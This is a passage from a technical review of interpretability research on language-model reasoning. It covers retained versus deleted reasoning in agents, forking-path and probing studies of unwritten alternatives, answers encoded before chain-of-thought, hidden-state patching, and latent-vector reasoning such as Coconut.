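Context length could also explain some of the drop, since *Reasoning Shift* found that long additional inputs make models check their work less. Models may also copy the style of their own history. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the chat format with plain text and kept only the earlier commands, Qwen3-8B wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87 percent of turns. Giving the agent equally long reasoning about other files would show how much of the drop depends on the old reasoning's content.

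### When kept notes help and when they mislead

A second experiment gives more direct evidence that models use what they wrote earlier, though it tested short notes in the agent's replies, such as "beta.log is unlocked", instead of its full reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 points at which such a note was correct, then announced that the job had switched the lock, so the file was now locked. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B was misled by the outdated note, moving the locked file in 31 cases when the note was in the prompt and in 10 when it wasn't. In 75 other cases, where a note correctly stated that a file was locked, keeping the note reduced wrong moves from 19 to 3.

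Anthropic states that keeping thinking blocks has no negative effect on Claude's performance. The Qwen results don't directly contradict this, because the notes did harm when the model acted without new reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could reason first, its actions followed the change more closely, and more so with the notes than without them. It still moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the job had switched the same file's lock earlier. The model may have confused the two announcements, since numbering them cut the errors from 26 to 13 in a repeat of the test.

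The agent's latest reasoning strongly affected what it did. Mouseli and Moayedi created 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used the reasoning it had written for that version. When they gave it the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 cases. Replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots gave no benefit, so the content mattered, not just the extra tokens. These tests changed only the reasoning for the current command, so they don't show that old reasoning has as much influence.

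Without reasoning, the model also tended to give outdated answers about the locks. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether files were locked and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. They then looked at pairs of one locked and one unlocked file, using only files whose current status differed from the last one stated. The model rated the locked file as more likely to be locked in only 28 percent of pairs, while guessing would give 50 percent. With its own reasoning in view, it did so in 77 percent.

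Old reasoning can partly replace new reasoning. At 400 saved decision points, the models had to choose a command without reasoning first. Keeping the earlier reasoning and replies reduced violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B, and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Keeping the replies alone worked about as well, probably because most of them contained a short note. Part of the improvement came from doing less. With its old reasoning but no new reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without its old reasoning.

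Keeping the full reasoning also helped more in longer tasks. In episodes of 16 turns with seven lock changes, Qwen3-8B reasoned before every command whether or not it kept its old reasoning. Keeping it lowered the violation rate from 4.6 to 1.7 percent and raised the success rate from 67 to 75 percent.

These experiments probably understate how much old reasoning can matter, because the agent could always reconstruct the locks from the messages in its prompt. In the Hangman games, the secret word existed only in the reasoning, and models rarely stuck with the same word after software deleted the reasoning. A model that loses a calculation can often redo it, but it can't recover an arbitrary choice it made only in the deleted text.

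## Alternatives and answers that were never written

Deleted reasoning was once text, so someone with access to the logs could in principle read it, but there is no such record of alternatives the model never wrote. Researchers can rerun a model many times from the same point to find out what else it might have written, but this doesn't show whether its hidden states represented those alternatives during the original run. Researchers have to read or change those states to find that out.

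### Where a text could have gone differently

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues introduced a method for finding the tokens at which a response could have taken another course. Forking Paths Analysis has four steps:

1. The model writes one response, called the base path.
2. At each position, researchers list the tokens that the model might plausibly have written there, including the one it did write.
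3. They let the model continue many times from each of these tokens and record the final answers.
4. They weight the answers by the probability of the token that led to them.

This gives an outcome distribution for each position t. For a possible answer A, its value is:

> o_t(A) = Σ_w P(w | text before t) × P(final answer is A | text before t, then w)

The sum is over the candidate tokens w. The table gives an example for the point in the odd-numbers trace where the model wrote "Wait". The figures are invented, and only three tokens are assumed to be plausible.

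| Candidate token | Probability of the token | Continuations that end in 2,500 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.6 | 95% | 0.57 |
| "16" | 0.3 | 50% | 0.15 |
| "But" | 0.1 | 80% | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.80 |

Before the software draws a token, the model has an 80 percent chance of answering 2,500. Drawing "Wait" raises that chance to 95 percent, and drawing "16" would have lowered it to 50 percent, so this position is a fork. If resampling from every later position still gives 2,500 at least 95 percent of the time, a researcher using that threshold would place the commitment point at "Wait".

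The average of the three possible new values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is still 80 percent. At every position, this weighted average equals the forecast before the draw. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* states the general rule that the next change in an exact forecast of the final outcome is zero on average. The forecast changes only because of which token the software happens to draw.

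Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues applied the method to seven tasks and found many forks, some at tokens that look trivial, such as a space in place of a colon. The analysis often takes millions of tokens for a single response, and small samples can make ordinary positions look like forks. If half of all continuations end in a particular answer, the share in a sample of 20 will typically be off by √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 continuations, the typical error is 1.6 points.

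Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Forking Fast*, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions. When they drew hundreds of continuations at each position, most of the apparent jumps disappeared. The outcome distribution stayed steady or drifted slowly, with a few sharp changes. Only 21 questions had a change that shifted more than a fifth of the probability between answers. Most tokens therefore make little difference to the answer, at least in short responses to multiple-choice questions.

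### Does the model represent the other branch?

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used steering to look for alternatives inside Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a profit of 10 percent, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3 percent profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss" and gave 3 percent loss as its answer. Resampling showed that the word "loss" was a fork, a point where a different word could lead to a different answer.

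To build a steering vector, the researchers averaged the hidden states from 500 responses that reached "3% profit" and subtracted the average from 500 that reached another answer. They added this vector from a chosen token onwards and sampled ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that ended in "3% profit" minus the share that did so without steering. Success was fairly high for starting tokens up to the word "loss" and nearly zero for later ones.

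Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated with how likely the right answer was without steering (R = 0.57, on logarithmic scales), which accounts for about a third of the variation. The steering experiments covered only four problems.

We would expect this sudden drop if both answers were available to the model before the fork and only one afterwards. But the text alone could also explain why steering failed, because the word "loss" was already in the context by then, and a response steered towards "profit" would have had to contradict the sentence before it.

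Zur and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the outcome distribution from the hidden state at each token. For comparison, they trained another on the hidden states of Google's Gemma-2 2B as it processed the same text. If the words alone revealed where Llama was heading, the two should have done about equally well. The researchers scored them by KL loss, which is 0 for a perfect prediction:

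> KL loss = Σ_A o_t(A) × ln(o_t(A) ÷ predicted probability of A)

The loss was 0.11 with Llama's own states and 0.19 with Gemma's. If the true distribution between two answers is 80 to 20, a prediction of 58 to 42 gives a loss of 0.11, and one of 50 to 50 gives 0.19. Llama's states therefore seem to hold information about its likely answers that is harder to get from the text.

This comparison used only ten problems, and Gemma was the smaller model. It may have been worse at the mathematics, so a stronger model given the same text might have matched Llama's own states. The researchers also tested the probes on held-out token positions. Neighbouring positions usually have similar outcome distributions, so predicting the distributions at these positions is easier than predicting them for new problems.

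In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for alternatives without training a probe. They compressed blocks of hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared. States from before the output carried information about correct continuations that the model didn't write, though the amount depended on the task and the quality of the model. The method describes averages over a dataset, so it can't show which alternatives a model represented in a particular response.

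Information about an alternative also doesn't prove that the model considered it. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a hidden state may reveal valid alternatives just because it represents the situation. For example, a model that represents an Othello board has information about every legal move, even if it has never worked out where most of them lead. The decoder may also have learned to work out the alternatives itself.

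### After the choice

Zur and colleagues' results concern alternatives before the model commits to an answer, and don't show that a rejected alternative persists afterwards. It could persist, because the earlier hidden states are still in the cache, but this requires testing whether the model uses those states when generating later tokens.

In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) ran such a test on sentences instead of reasoning. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted. The word "ran" rules out this reading, because "the deer" has to be its subject. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. The rejected reading is an alternative that the text never states.

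Ding then measured how the model read a new fragment, such as "While the nurse washed the baby":

> L = log P("While the nurse washed the baby") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

A higher L means that the model is readier to treat the baby as the one being washed. The missing comma or the verb in the first sentence could also raise L, so Ding compared four versions of that sentence:

> residue = (L after "hunted the deer" − L after "slept the deer") − (L after "hunted, the deer" − L after "slept, the deer")

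"Slept" can't take "the deer" as its object, so the "slept" versions never suggest the rejected reading. The residue was positive in all 22 models in this experiment and averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of treating the baby as the object. That is 76 percent of the effect of a sentence in which the man does hunt the deer. In text written by 12 models, the effect also raised the share of continuations with an object by 5 percentage points on average.

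Ding used patching to find where the models stored the rejected reading, replacing the hidden states of "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where "the deer" is the subject of "ran" from the start. Across nine models, 37 percent of the residue remained, and in the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, no clear effect remained. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" made almost no difference. The model computes the states of "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and never revises them, so the old reading stays in the cache.

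Asking a model about the rejected reading is a poor way to measure how that reading affects later text. Models often answer yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", but the sentences that most often led to a yes weren't the ones with the largest effect on later text.

A model can thus still represent an unwritten alternative after reading the words that ruled it out. It is less clear whether this also happens with approaches to a problem. Ding's models were reading a sentence someone else had written, and the ambiguous words stayed in the text. If a model represents an approach but never begins to write it, the text may contain no such words.

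### Planned rhymes

In Anthropic's 2025 rhyming experiment, suppressing the planned word "rabbit" made the line end in "habit", so the plan affected the line. This alone doesn't show that the model already represented "habit" as a second choice, because it could have found that rhyme after "rabbit" was suppressed.

A probe may detect the coming rhyme at a position where the model doesn't use that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a position as a causally active planning site only if replacing the state there with one from a run with a different rhyme redirects the line.

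Results on open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B. A feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active there after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when no rhyme was due. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature was no more active at the line break than on words that don't rhyme with "night", and steering there didn't work.

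*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no plan for the rhyme at the line break in smaller open models. Across 8,640 composed lines, interventions at the break did not change the rhyme, but applying the same vectors where the model wrote the rhyming word did. These models apparently choose the rhyme only when they write that word. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger, so size may explain part of the difference, but Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are almost the same size.

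Larger models may also use a method that requires little planning. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), features that mark the approaching end of a line become active about halfway through the second line. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme. The text still contains the first rhyming word, so the model doesn't have to store a plan before then.

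Rhyme may be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small models for features in code and cooking comparable to those for rhyme, and found none. It suggests that models have distinct features for rhyme groups because poems and nursery rhymes are so common on the web. Models may plan in other subjects in ways this method can't detect.

### Answers that form before the reasoning

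A model may also represent an answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt ended in "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the final colon. They subtracted the average state before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers to get a direction, then scored 500 new questions by how closely their states aligned with it.

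They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question whose final answer was "yes" scores higher than one whose final answer was "no". Guessing gives 0.5. In another test, they replaced the model's reasoning with a version that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models for both tests, and the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned instead of answering directly.

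| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | +1.2 points | 52–78% |
| Judging whether an action is appropriate | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 10–38% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.81–0.96 | +9.4 points | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | +9.7 points | 18–40% |

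The answer was hardest to predict for logical deduction, where the models gained most from reasoning. On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answers almost perfectly, yet wrong reasoning changed more than half of them. The models seem to have strongly favored one answer from the start, but the reasoning text could still change it.

Cox and colleagues interpret the probe in a similar way. They think it probably detects a general concept, such as "impossible", rather than a decision, such as "my answer is A". An observer can then infer the answer from the concept.

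They also tested whether this direction affects the answer. Steering against the model's original answer changed it in more than half of cases. Random vectors of the same size changed fewer answers, especially in the larger models. However, they added the vector at every token the model generated, not at the final colon. The test therefore shows that the direction matters during the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the state before the reasoning determined the answer.

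The steered reasoning was often strange. One model justified "telling on people" by calling it whistleblowing, a false premise that supported the new answer. Another correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged that same statement implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that steering hadn't simply broken the models, because choosing a false premise to fit a conclusion takes working reasoning. In a sample of 200 such responses, 47 had false premises that supported the answer, and 40 had true premises that didn't support it. But 108 had false premises that didn't support the answer either, which looks more like general damage.

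The results carried over poorly to a reasoning model. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed only slightly more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models rely more on what they write.

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues directly changed language models' internal states before the models wrote any reasoning. In problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, A = ?", a probe could read the value of B with 99.7 percent accuracy before Qwen2.5-7B wrote any reasoning. For A, which takes two steps to compute, the probe's accuracy was 54.7 percent before the reasoning and 100 percent during it.

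The researchers then replaced the hidden states where the model had worked out B with states from a problem in which B = 2 + 3. In all 2,000 test cases, the model gave the answer to the other problem, in this example 6 instead of 7. When they repeated the experiment but made the model continue from the reasoning for the original problem, it gave the original answer in all 2,000 cases. The early result therefore affected the answer only through what the model wrote. This fits Li's finding that conclusions stored in the cache control an immediate decision but lose their influence once the model writes out its reasoning.

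Kudo and colleagues also included values that weren't needed to solve the problem. In one format, a probe could read such a value with 99.1 percent accuracy before the reasoning began, but with at most 34.5 percent accuracy afterwards. The model had worked out the value, never written it down, and then largely stopped representing it. The cache still held the earlier states, but the later states made little or no use of them.

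### When a model settles on an answer

Many answers form during the reasoning instead of before it. To find out when, researchers usually cut a trace short and make the model answer immediately. Forking Paths Analysis lets the model finish, so it measures something different. In an example from *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, two traces each have a 50 percent chance of ending correctly, but if the model has to answer immediately, the chance of a correct answer is 75 percent in one trace and 25 percent in the other.

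Forcing a model to answer may also lead it to work out an answer that it hadn't reached when the trace stopped. Shkolnikov argues, in the case of secret numbers, that a question adds tokens and so changes the model's state. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that a forced answer can draw on all the earlier text and on a few extra passes through the model.

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) applied the method on a large scale in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They cut traces from five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length. On GPQA Diamond, the models' accuracy ranged from 31 to 42 percent with no reasoning and from 49 to 73 percent with all of it. The probability of the eventual answer generally rose as more of the trace was included, whether that answer was right or wrong. On 7 to 11 percent of the questions, the models were right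 without the reasoning but wrong with all of it.

They also checked that the content of the reasoning caused these changes. On GPQA Diamond and a second test, the models' own traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. Random tokens of the same length changed it by −4 to +4 points, and reasoning about a different question changed it by −18 to +3. The models' own traces with the tokens shuffled raised accuracy by at most 11 points, so the individual words helped somewhat even out of order.

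The gradual rise may hide sudden changes in individual traces. If ten traces each jumped from no confidence to full confidence, each at a different tenth of its length, their average would still rise smoothly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found such jumps in most traces, with a single sentence taking the model from no clear guess to its final answer. This typically happened after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b.

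The measured point of commitment comes later when the answer has to stay stable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only if its forced answer is correct and remains correct at every later step. On arithmetic problems, models often gave the right answer early and then lost it, and stable commitment came near the end. Wrong answers can settle early. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), which tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images, the wrong option was already ranked first halfway through the reasoning in 33.8 percent of the model's errors and stayed first at every later check.

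*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures the gap between settling on an answer and stating it. Commitment time is the first token at which the eventual answer is clearly ahead and stays ahead, and answer onset is the first token at which a reader can tell what the answer is:

> lead = answer onset − commitment time

If the answer 2,500 is clearly ahead from token 40 onwards and appears in the text at token 100, the lead is 60 tokens. During those tokens, the model consistently favors 2,500 but has not yet written it.

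Researchers can test whether such a preference has an effect by removing it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer token from models' hidden states. The effect was largest in a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, where the removal changed whether the answer was correct on 55 percent of the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did so on at most 23 percent of mathematics problems.

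### Correct answers from failed reasoning

A model can write faulty reasoning even when some of its hidden states could have helped it reach the right answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. They ran each problem with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the final number. They then copied the hidden state of one token from the reasoning into the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

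Llama solved 84.6 percent of the problems with reasoning and 8.7 percent without it. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5 percent of the problems, including all but six of those Llama had failed to solve with reasoning.

One of the problems is to work out how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. Llama's written reasoning did not account for there being three cats, and it answered 6 days. When the researchers copied in the state of the word "need" from near the start of that reasoning, the model wrote a new calculation that included all three cats and reached the correct answer of 2 days.

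The 99.5 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because each problem had so many chances to succeed. A trace of 150 tokens, tested at 16 layers, gives 2,400 patches. If each patch had an independent 0.2 percent chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed on about 99 percent of problems (1 − 0.998^2,400). The actual share of successful patches was much higher than 0.2 percent, with a median of 8.1 percent in failed traces and usually a higher share in correct ones.

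To check whether the content of the states mattered, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced the copied states with random vectors of the same size. Only 20.7 percent still led to the right answer, so most of the successes, but not all, depended on the content.

The copied state may just have made the model reason despite the instruction to give only a number, so this result doesn't show that the state contained the solution. A patched model was right 62.5 percent of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8 percent when it gave only a final answer. Patches from the first quarter of a trace also worked best, although the model had done little of the calculation by then. When the model had enough room to write, the best single patch location in the first quarter worked for up to 80 percent of problems, while the best location in any later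 quarter worked for at most 24 percent.

The evidence for stored answers is better when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, which left little room for new reasoning. In this test, the model solved the most problems with patches from the last quarter of a trace, but only after the researchers had searched at least 50 locations. The test also included correct traces, whose last quarter would often contain the answer anyway.

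Even if a state from a failed trace held useful information, the model may have been unable to use it until patching made it accessible. Patching puts the state at the last position of a fresh prompt, where it directly affects the next token without the mistaken steps in the context. In the original run, the model had to retrieve the information at later tokens from among everything else in the cache, with those steps still in the context.

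Two more comparisons would help separate these explanations. Researchers could copy in states from the reasoning on an unrelated problem. If the state for the word "need" from a question about train times worked as well as the one from the question about cats, the state would be prompting the model to reason, not supplying a solution. Researchers could also let the model retry each failed problem without a patch, since it might have found some of the recovered answers by trying again.

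## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

In an ordinary model, the last layer's output affects later tokens only through the word the software samples from it. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their design, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), feeds that output, called the last hidden state, back in as the next input, so the model can take several steps without choosing a word.

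### Feeding a hidden state back in

| Step | Ordinary model | Coconut during latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes the final hidden state, h | Computes the final hidden state, h |
| 2 | Converts h into a probability for every token | Skips this step |
| 3 | Software draws one token | Skips this step |
| 4 | Looks up the starting vector of that token | Skips this step |
| 5 | Processes the token's starting vector at the next position | Processes h at the next position |

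Suppose that in the odd-numbers trace, "Wait" has a probability of 60 percent, "16" has 30 percent and "But" has 10 percent. Once the software draws "Wait", the next position starts from the same vector as it would if "Wait" had been almost certain. Coconut would instead pass on the hidden state that produced all three probabilities, so it doesn't have to drop "16" at this step, though it may do so later.

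In Coconut, an input no longer has to be the starting vector of a token, which breaks one premise of the argument that a model carries forward only its text. The question still determines every latent step, because the model samples nothing until it writes again. The bigger change is that a result from the last layer re-enters at the first, so a chain of unwritten steps can be longer than the number of layers. Each latent step also has its own position, and its keys and values stay in the cache like those of a word.

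Hao and colleagues trained Coconut from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They first taught the model to write out its reasoning, then replaced the written steps one at a time, starting with the first, with one or two latent vectors each. Training scored only the remaining text, so the vectors had to help the model predict that text but didn't have to reproduce the missing words.

### Several branches in one vector

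The main theoretical case for latent reasoning is that one vector can represent several branches of a search at once, which researchers call superposition. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer model can search a graph this way. Take a graph with these arrows:

> A → B → D
>
> A → C → E → F
>
> G → H

The model has to work out whether F or H is reachable from A. If it writes down one node at a time, it may follow A, B and D to a dead end and have to go back. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, each latent step instead adds every node that is one arrow further away:

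> latent step c = (sum of the vectors of all nodes reachable within c arrows) ÷ √(number of those nodes)

| Latent step | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |

The model's first layer copies both ends of each arrow to one position. In the second layer, the current latent step attends to arrows that start at nodes it already contains and adds the nodes they point to. A final operation removes noise and makes the weights equal. After step 3, the vector contains F with a weight of 0.41 and H with a weight of 0, so the model answers F.

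The number of latent steps needed is the graph's diameter, which is the length of the shortest route between the two nodes that are farthest apart. The best known method for fixed-depth models that write out their steps takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, so the theorem doesn't establish a strict advantage for vectors.

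The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. It assumes that the tokens' vectors are all at right angles to each other, which requires at least as many numbers per vector as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Qwen3-14B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, but its vectors have only 5,120 numbers. Vectors that are almost at right angles could need fewer numbers, but the proof doesn't cover them.

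This construction discards nothing. The dead end D stays in the vector with the same weight as the answer F, and an observer could still decode D at the end.

### What trained models learn

Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer models from scratch on graph questions. Models that used latent steps were almost always right, while models that wrote out their reasoning were right about 75 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The vectors were most similar to the nodes the search had just reached, especially those on the right route, and less similar to nodes reached earlier. A dead end would therefore tend to fade from the vectors in a trained model, unlike in the theorem. The training data showed only the right route, so the models learned to represent the other nodes without direct supervision. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training could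 produce this behaviour.

Hao and colleagues saw signs of a similar search in GPT-2. Their test, ProsQA, gives invented facts such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. To measure the probability of each branch, they made the model write out the rest of its reasoning after one or two latent steps. In one example, the most likely next concept after one step was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two steps it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. The model had apparently kept the second branch available while giving the first a higher probability. But an ordinary model also assigns probabilities to several next words, so this doesn't show that Coconut was exploring the branches in parallel.

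Their own comparisons raise a further doubt. They repeated the training without the latent steps, then again with pause tokens in place of those steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | School mathematics (GSM8k) | Logic (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's training with pause tokens | 24.1 | 96.6 |
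| Coconut's training without latent steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

Nearly all of Coconut's advantage on ProsQA came from its training schedule, even though Hao and colleagues had designed the test to require search. The latent steps did help in mathematics, but there the model did worse than one that wrote out its reasoning.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, examined three kinds of latent reasoning. The first, Soft Thinking, needs no training. It feeds the model a weighted average of the tokens' starting vectors, for example 0.6 times "Wait" plus 0.3 times "16" plus 0.1 times "But". In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, these mixtures had almost the same effect as the likeliest token alone. A single token dominated most of the mixtures, and many of the others combined punctuation marks. Another model, Pythia-1B, turned even equal mixtures of tokens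 into a near-certain prediction in its last layers. This tendency grew during training, which suggests that learning to predict single words teaches a model to settle on one.

The second kind was Coconut built on a pretrained model. Across four models, removing the latent steps lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already dominant at the first latent step, so the models seem to have computed it while processing the question and then copied it through the remaining steps.

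Only the third kind, small models trained from scratch, showed signs of superposition. Their latent steps favoured the correct next node but left substantial probability on its neighbours. Removing the steps cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. This drop overstates how much the search contributed, because guessing between the two possible answers would be right about 50 percent of the time. The models had learned to name a different node depending on the number of latent steps, so without any steps they may have named an early node instead of the answer.

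The width of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers. With about 15 million parameters, a model with 2 layers and vectors of 768 numbers reached 96 percent. One of similar size with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers reached 72 percent, and did nearly as well without latent steps. This fits the theorem, which requires the vector to be wide enough to keep the nodes apart.

*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments that found no benefit from training on several valid solutions to each problem, either for Coconut or for CODI, a method that trains a latent model to match the hidden states of one that writes its reasoning. Such training might have helped if latent steps readily held several lines of reasoning.

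### Changing course without words

The reversals in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* occurred in Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with a different design. It runs its hidden states through the same four layers repeatedly before it writes a word. Its training varied the number of passes, so its last layers can turn the state after any pass into an answer. Cui and Ye used this to record which of four options the model favoured after each of 30 passes, on 260 questions with 25 orderings of the options.

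One question asks what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. The model first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye call this backtracking and found it in 32 percent of instances.

Of the reversals, 72 percent were away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, 22 percent from the second closest, and 6 percent from the least close. These figures add up to 100 percent, so they apparently cover only reversals away from wrong options. The rate expected by chance would then be about 33 percent, not the 25 percent that Cui and Ye give, but 72 percent is still far above that.

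Instances with backtracking were 34 percent more accurate than the others, which is probably a relative difference. The model switched to the right answer in 52 percent of the instances with backtracking, so a relative difference means the others were about 39 percent correct. A gap of 34 percentage points would put them at about 18 percent, which is worse than guessing. The comparison doesn't show how much backtracking helps, because the model may backtrack on different questions from those where it keeps its first choice. Comparing the accuracy of all its answers after each pass would be a better test.

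The answer options affected the search. The model's probabilities took 54 percent more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes.

Cui and Ye give no overall figure for how probable the dropped answer remained after a switch. A dropped answer is less likely to persist in Huginn than in Coconut because each pass in Huginn replaces the previous state, so the answer remains only if the new state still represents it. Coconut keeps its earlier latent steps in the cache.

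Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They ran Coconut and CODI models several times on yes-or-no questions and kept those on which some runs ended in "yes" and others in "no". At each latent step, they measured the support for the weaker answer:

> superposition score = the smaller of P(yes) and P(no)

If a step gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent and "no" 30 percent, the score is 0.3. The maximum is 0.5. Reading the probabilities through the normal answer format gave a low score from the start, as if the answer were already settled. Putting the latent step into a separate prompt and reading the next-word probabilities there gave a much higher score, which fell clearly only at the last step.

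A losing answer can therefore stay readable after the model's output stops favoring it. However, the result depends on the method of reading, and the separate prompt may itself make the weaker answer more likely. The experiment was also limited to questions on which the models' answers wavered, and it didn't test whether the weaker answer affected anything later.

Li, Bai and colleagues found that early latent steps can have lasting effects. In models that wrote out their reasoning, changing one step mostly affected the next one. In latent models, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early step to the last.

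### A chess model that does not need its latent steps

In *The Weight of Silence* (July 2026), Kshirsagar argues that training with latent reasoning can improve a model even if the model doesn't use the vectors' content afterwards. He trained Qwen3-14B to write a five-section explanation before choosing a chess move, then replaced the first two sections with four latent steps. The model chose a legal move in 48 of 100 test positions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves raised this to 61 and eliminated false claims of checkmate, which the model had made in 19 positions.

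Kshirsagar then changed what the four latent positions contained, both before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of legal moves. The trained model scored 58 here instead of 61 because of small numerical differences between runs.

| Content of the latent positions | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
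| One average vector, the same for every board | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same size | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The average vector and the random vectors contain no information about the board, yet using them barely reduced the model's performance. Only unfamiliar inputs seriously reduced it. The model had never been given a vector of zeros, and it had learned to ignore padding tokens, which it now had to attend to.

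The latent steps also varied little from board to board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Vectors this similar can still differ in small ways that carry information, so the replacements are better evidence that the model didn't depend on their content.

Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement came from changes to the weights, and that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more robust. With zeros, the model kept 2 percent of its normal performance before reinforcement learning and 16 percent after. But it lost about the same number of legal moves, 47 before and 49 after, so it looks more robust only when the loss is measured as a proportion.

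The model also had little need for its latent steps, because the whole board was in the prompt and three of the five sections of reasoning were still in words. When Kshirsagar replaced a third section with latent steps, legal moves fell to 19 percent, and he stopped there. The study covers one training run per version of one model, in one game. At every stage, the model's moves matched a chess engine's first choice only 9 or 10 percent of the time, so by that measure they got no better.

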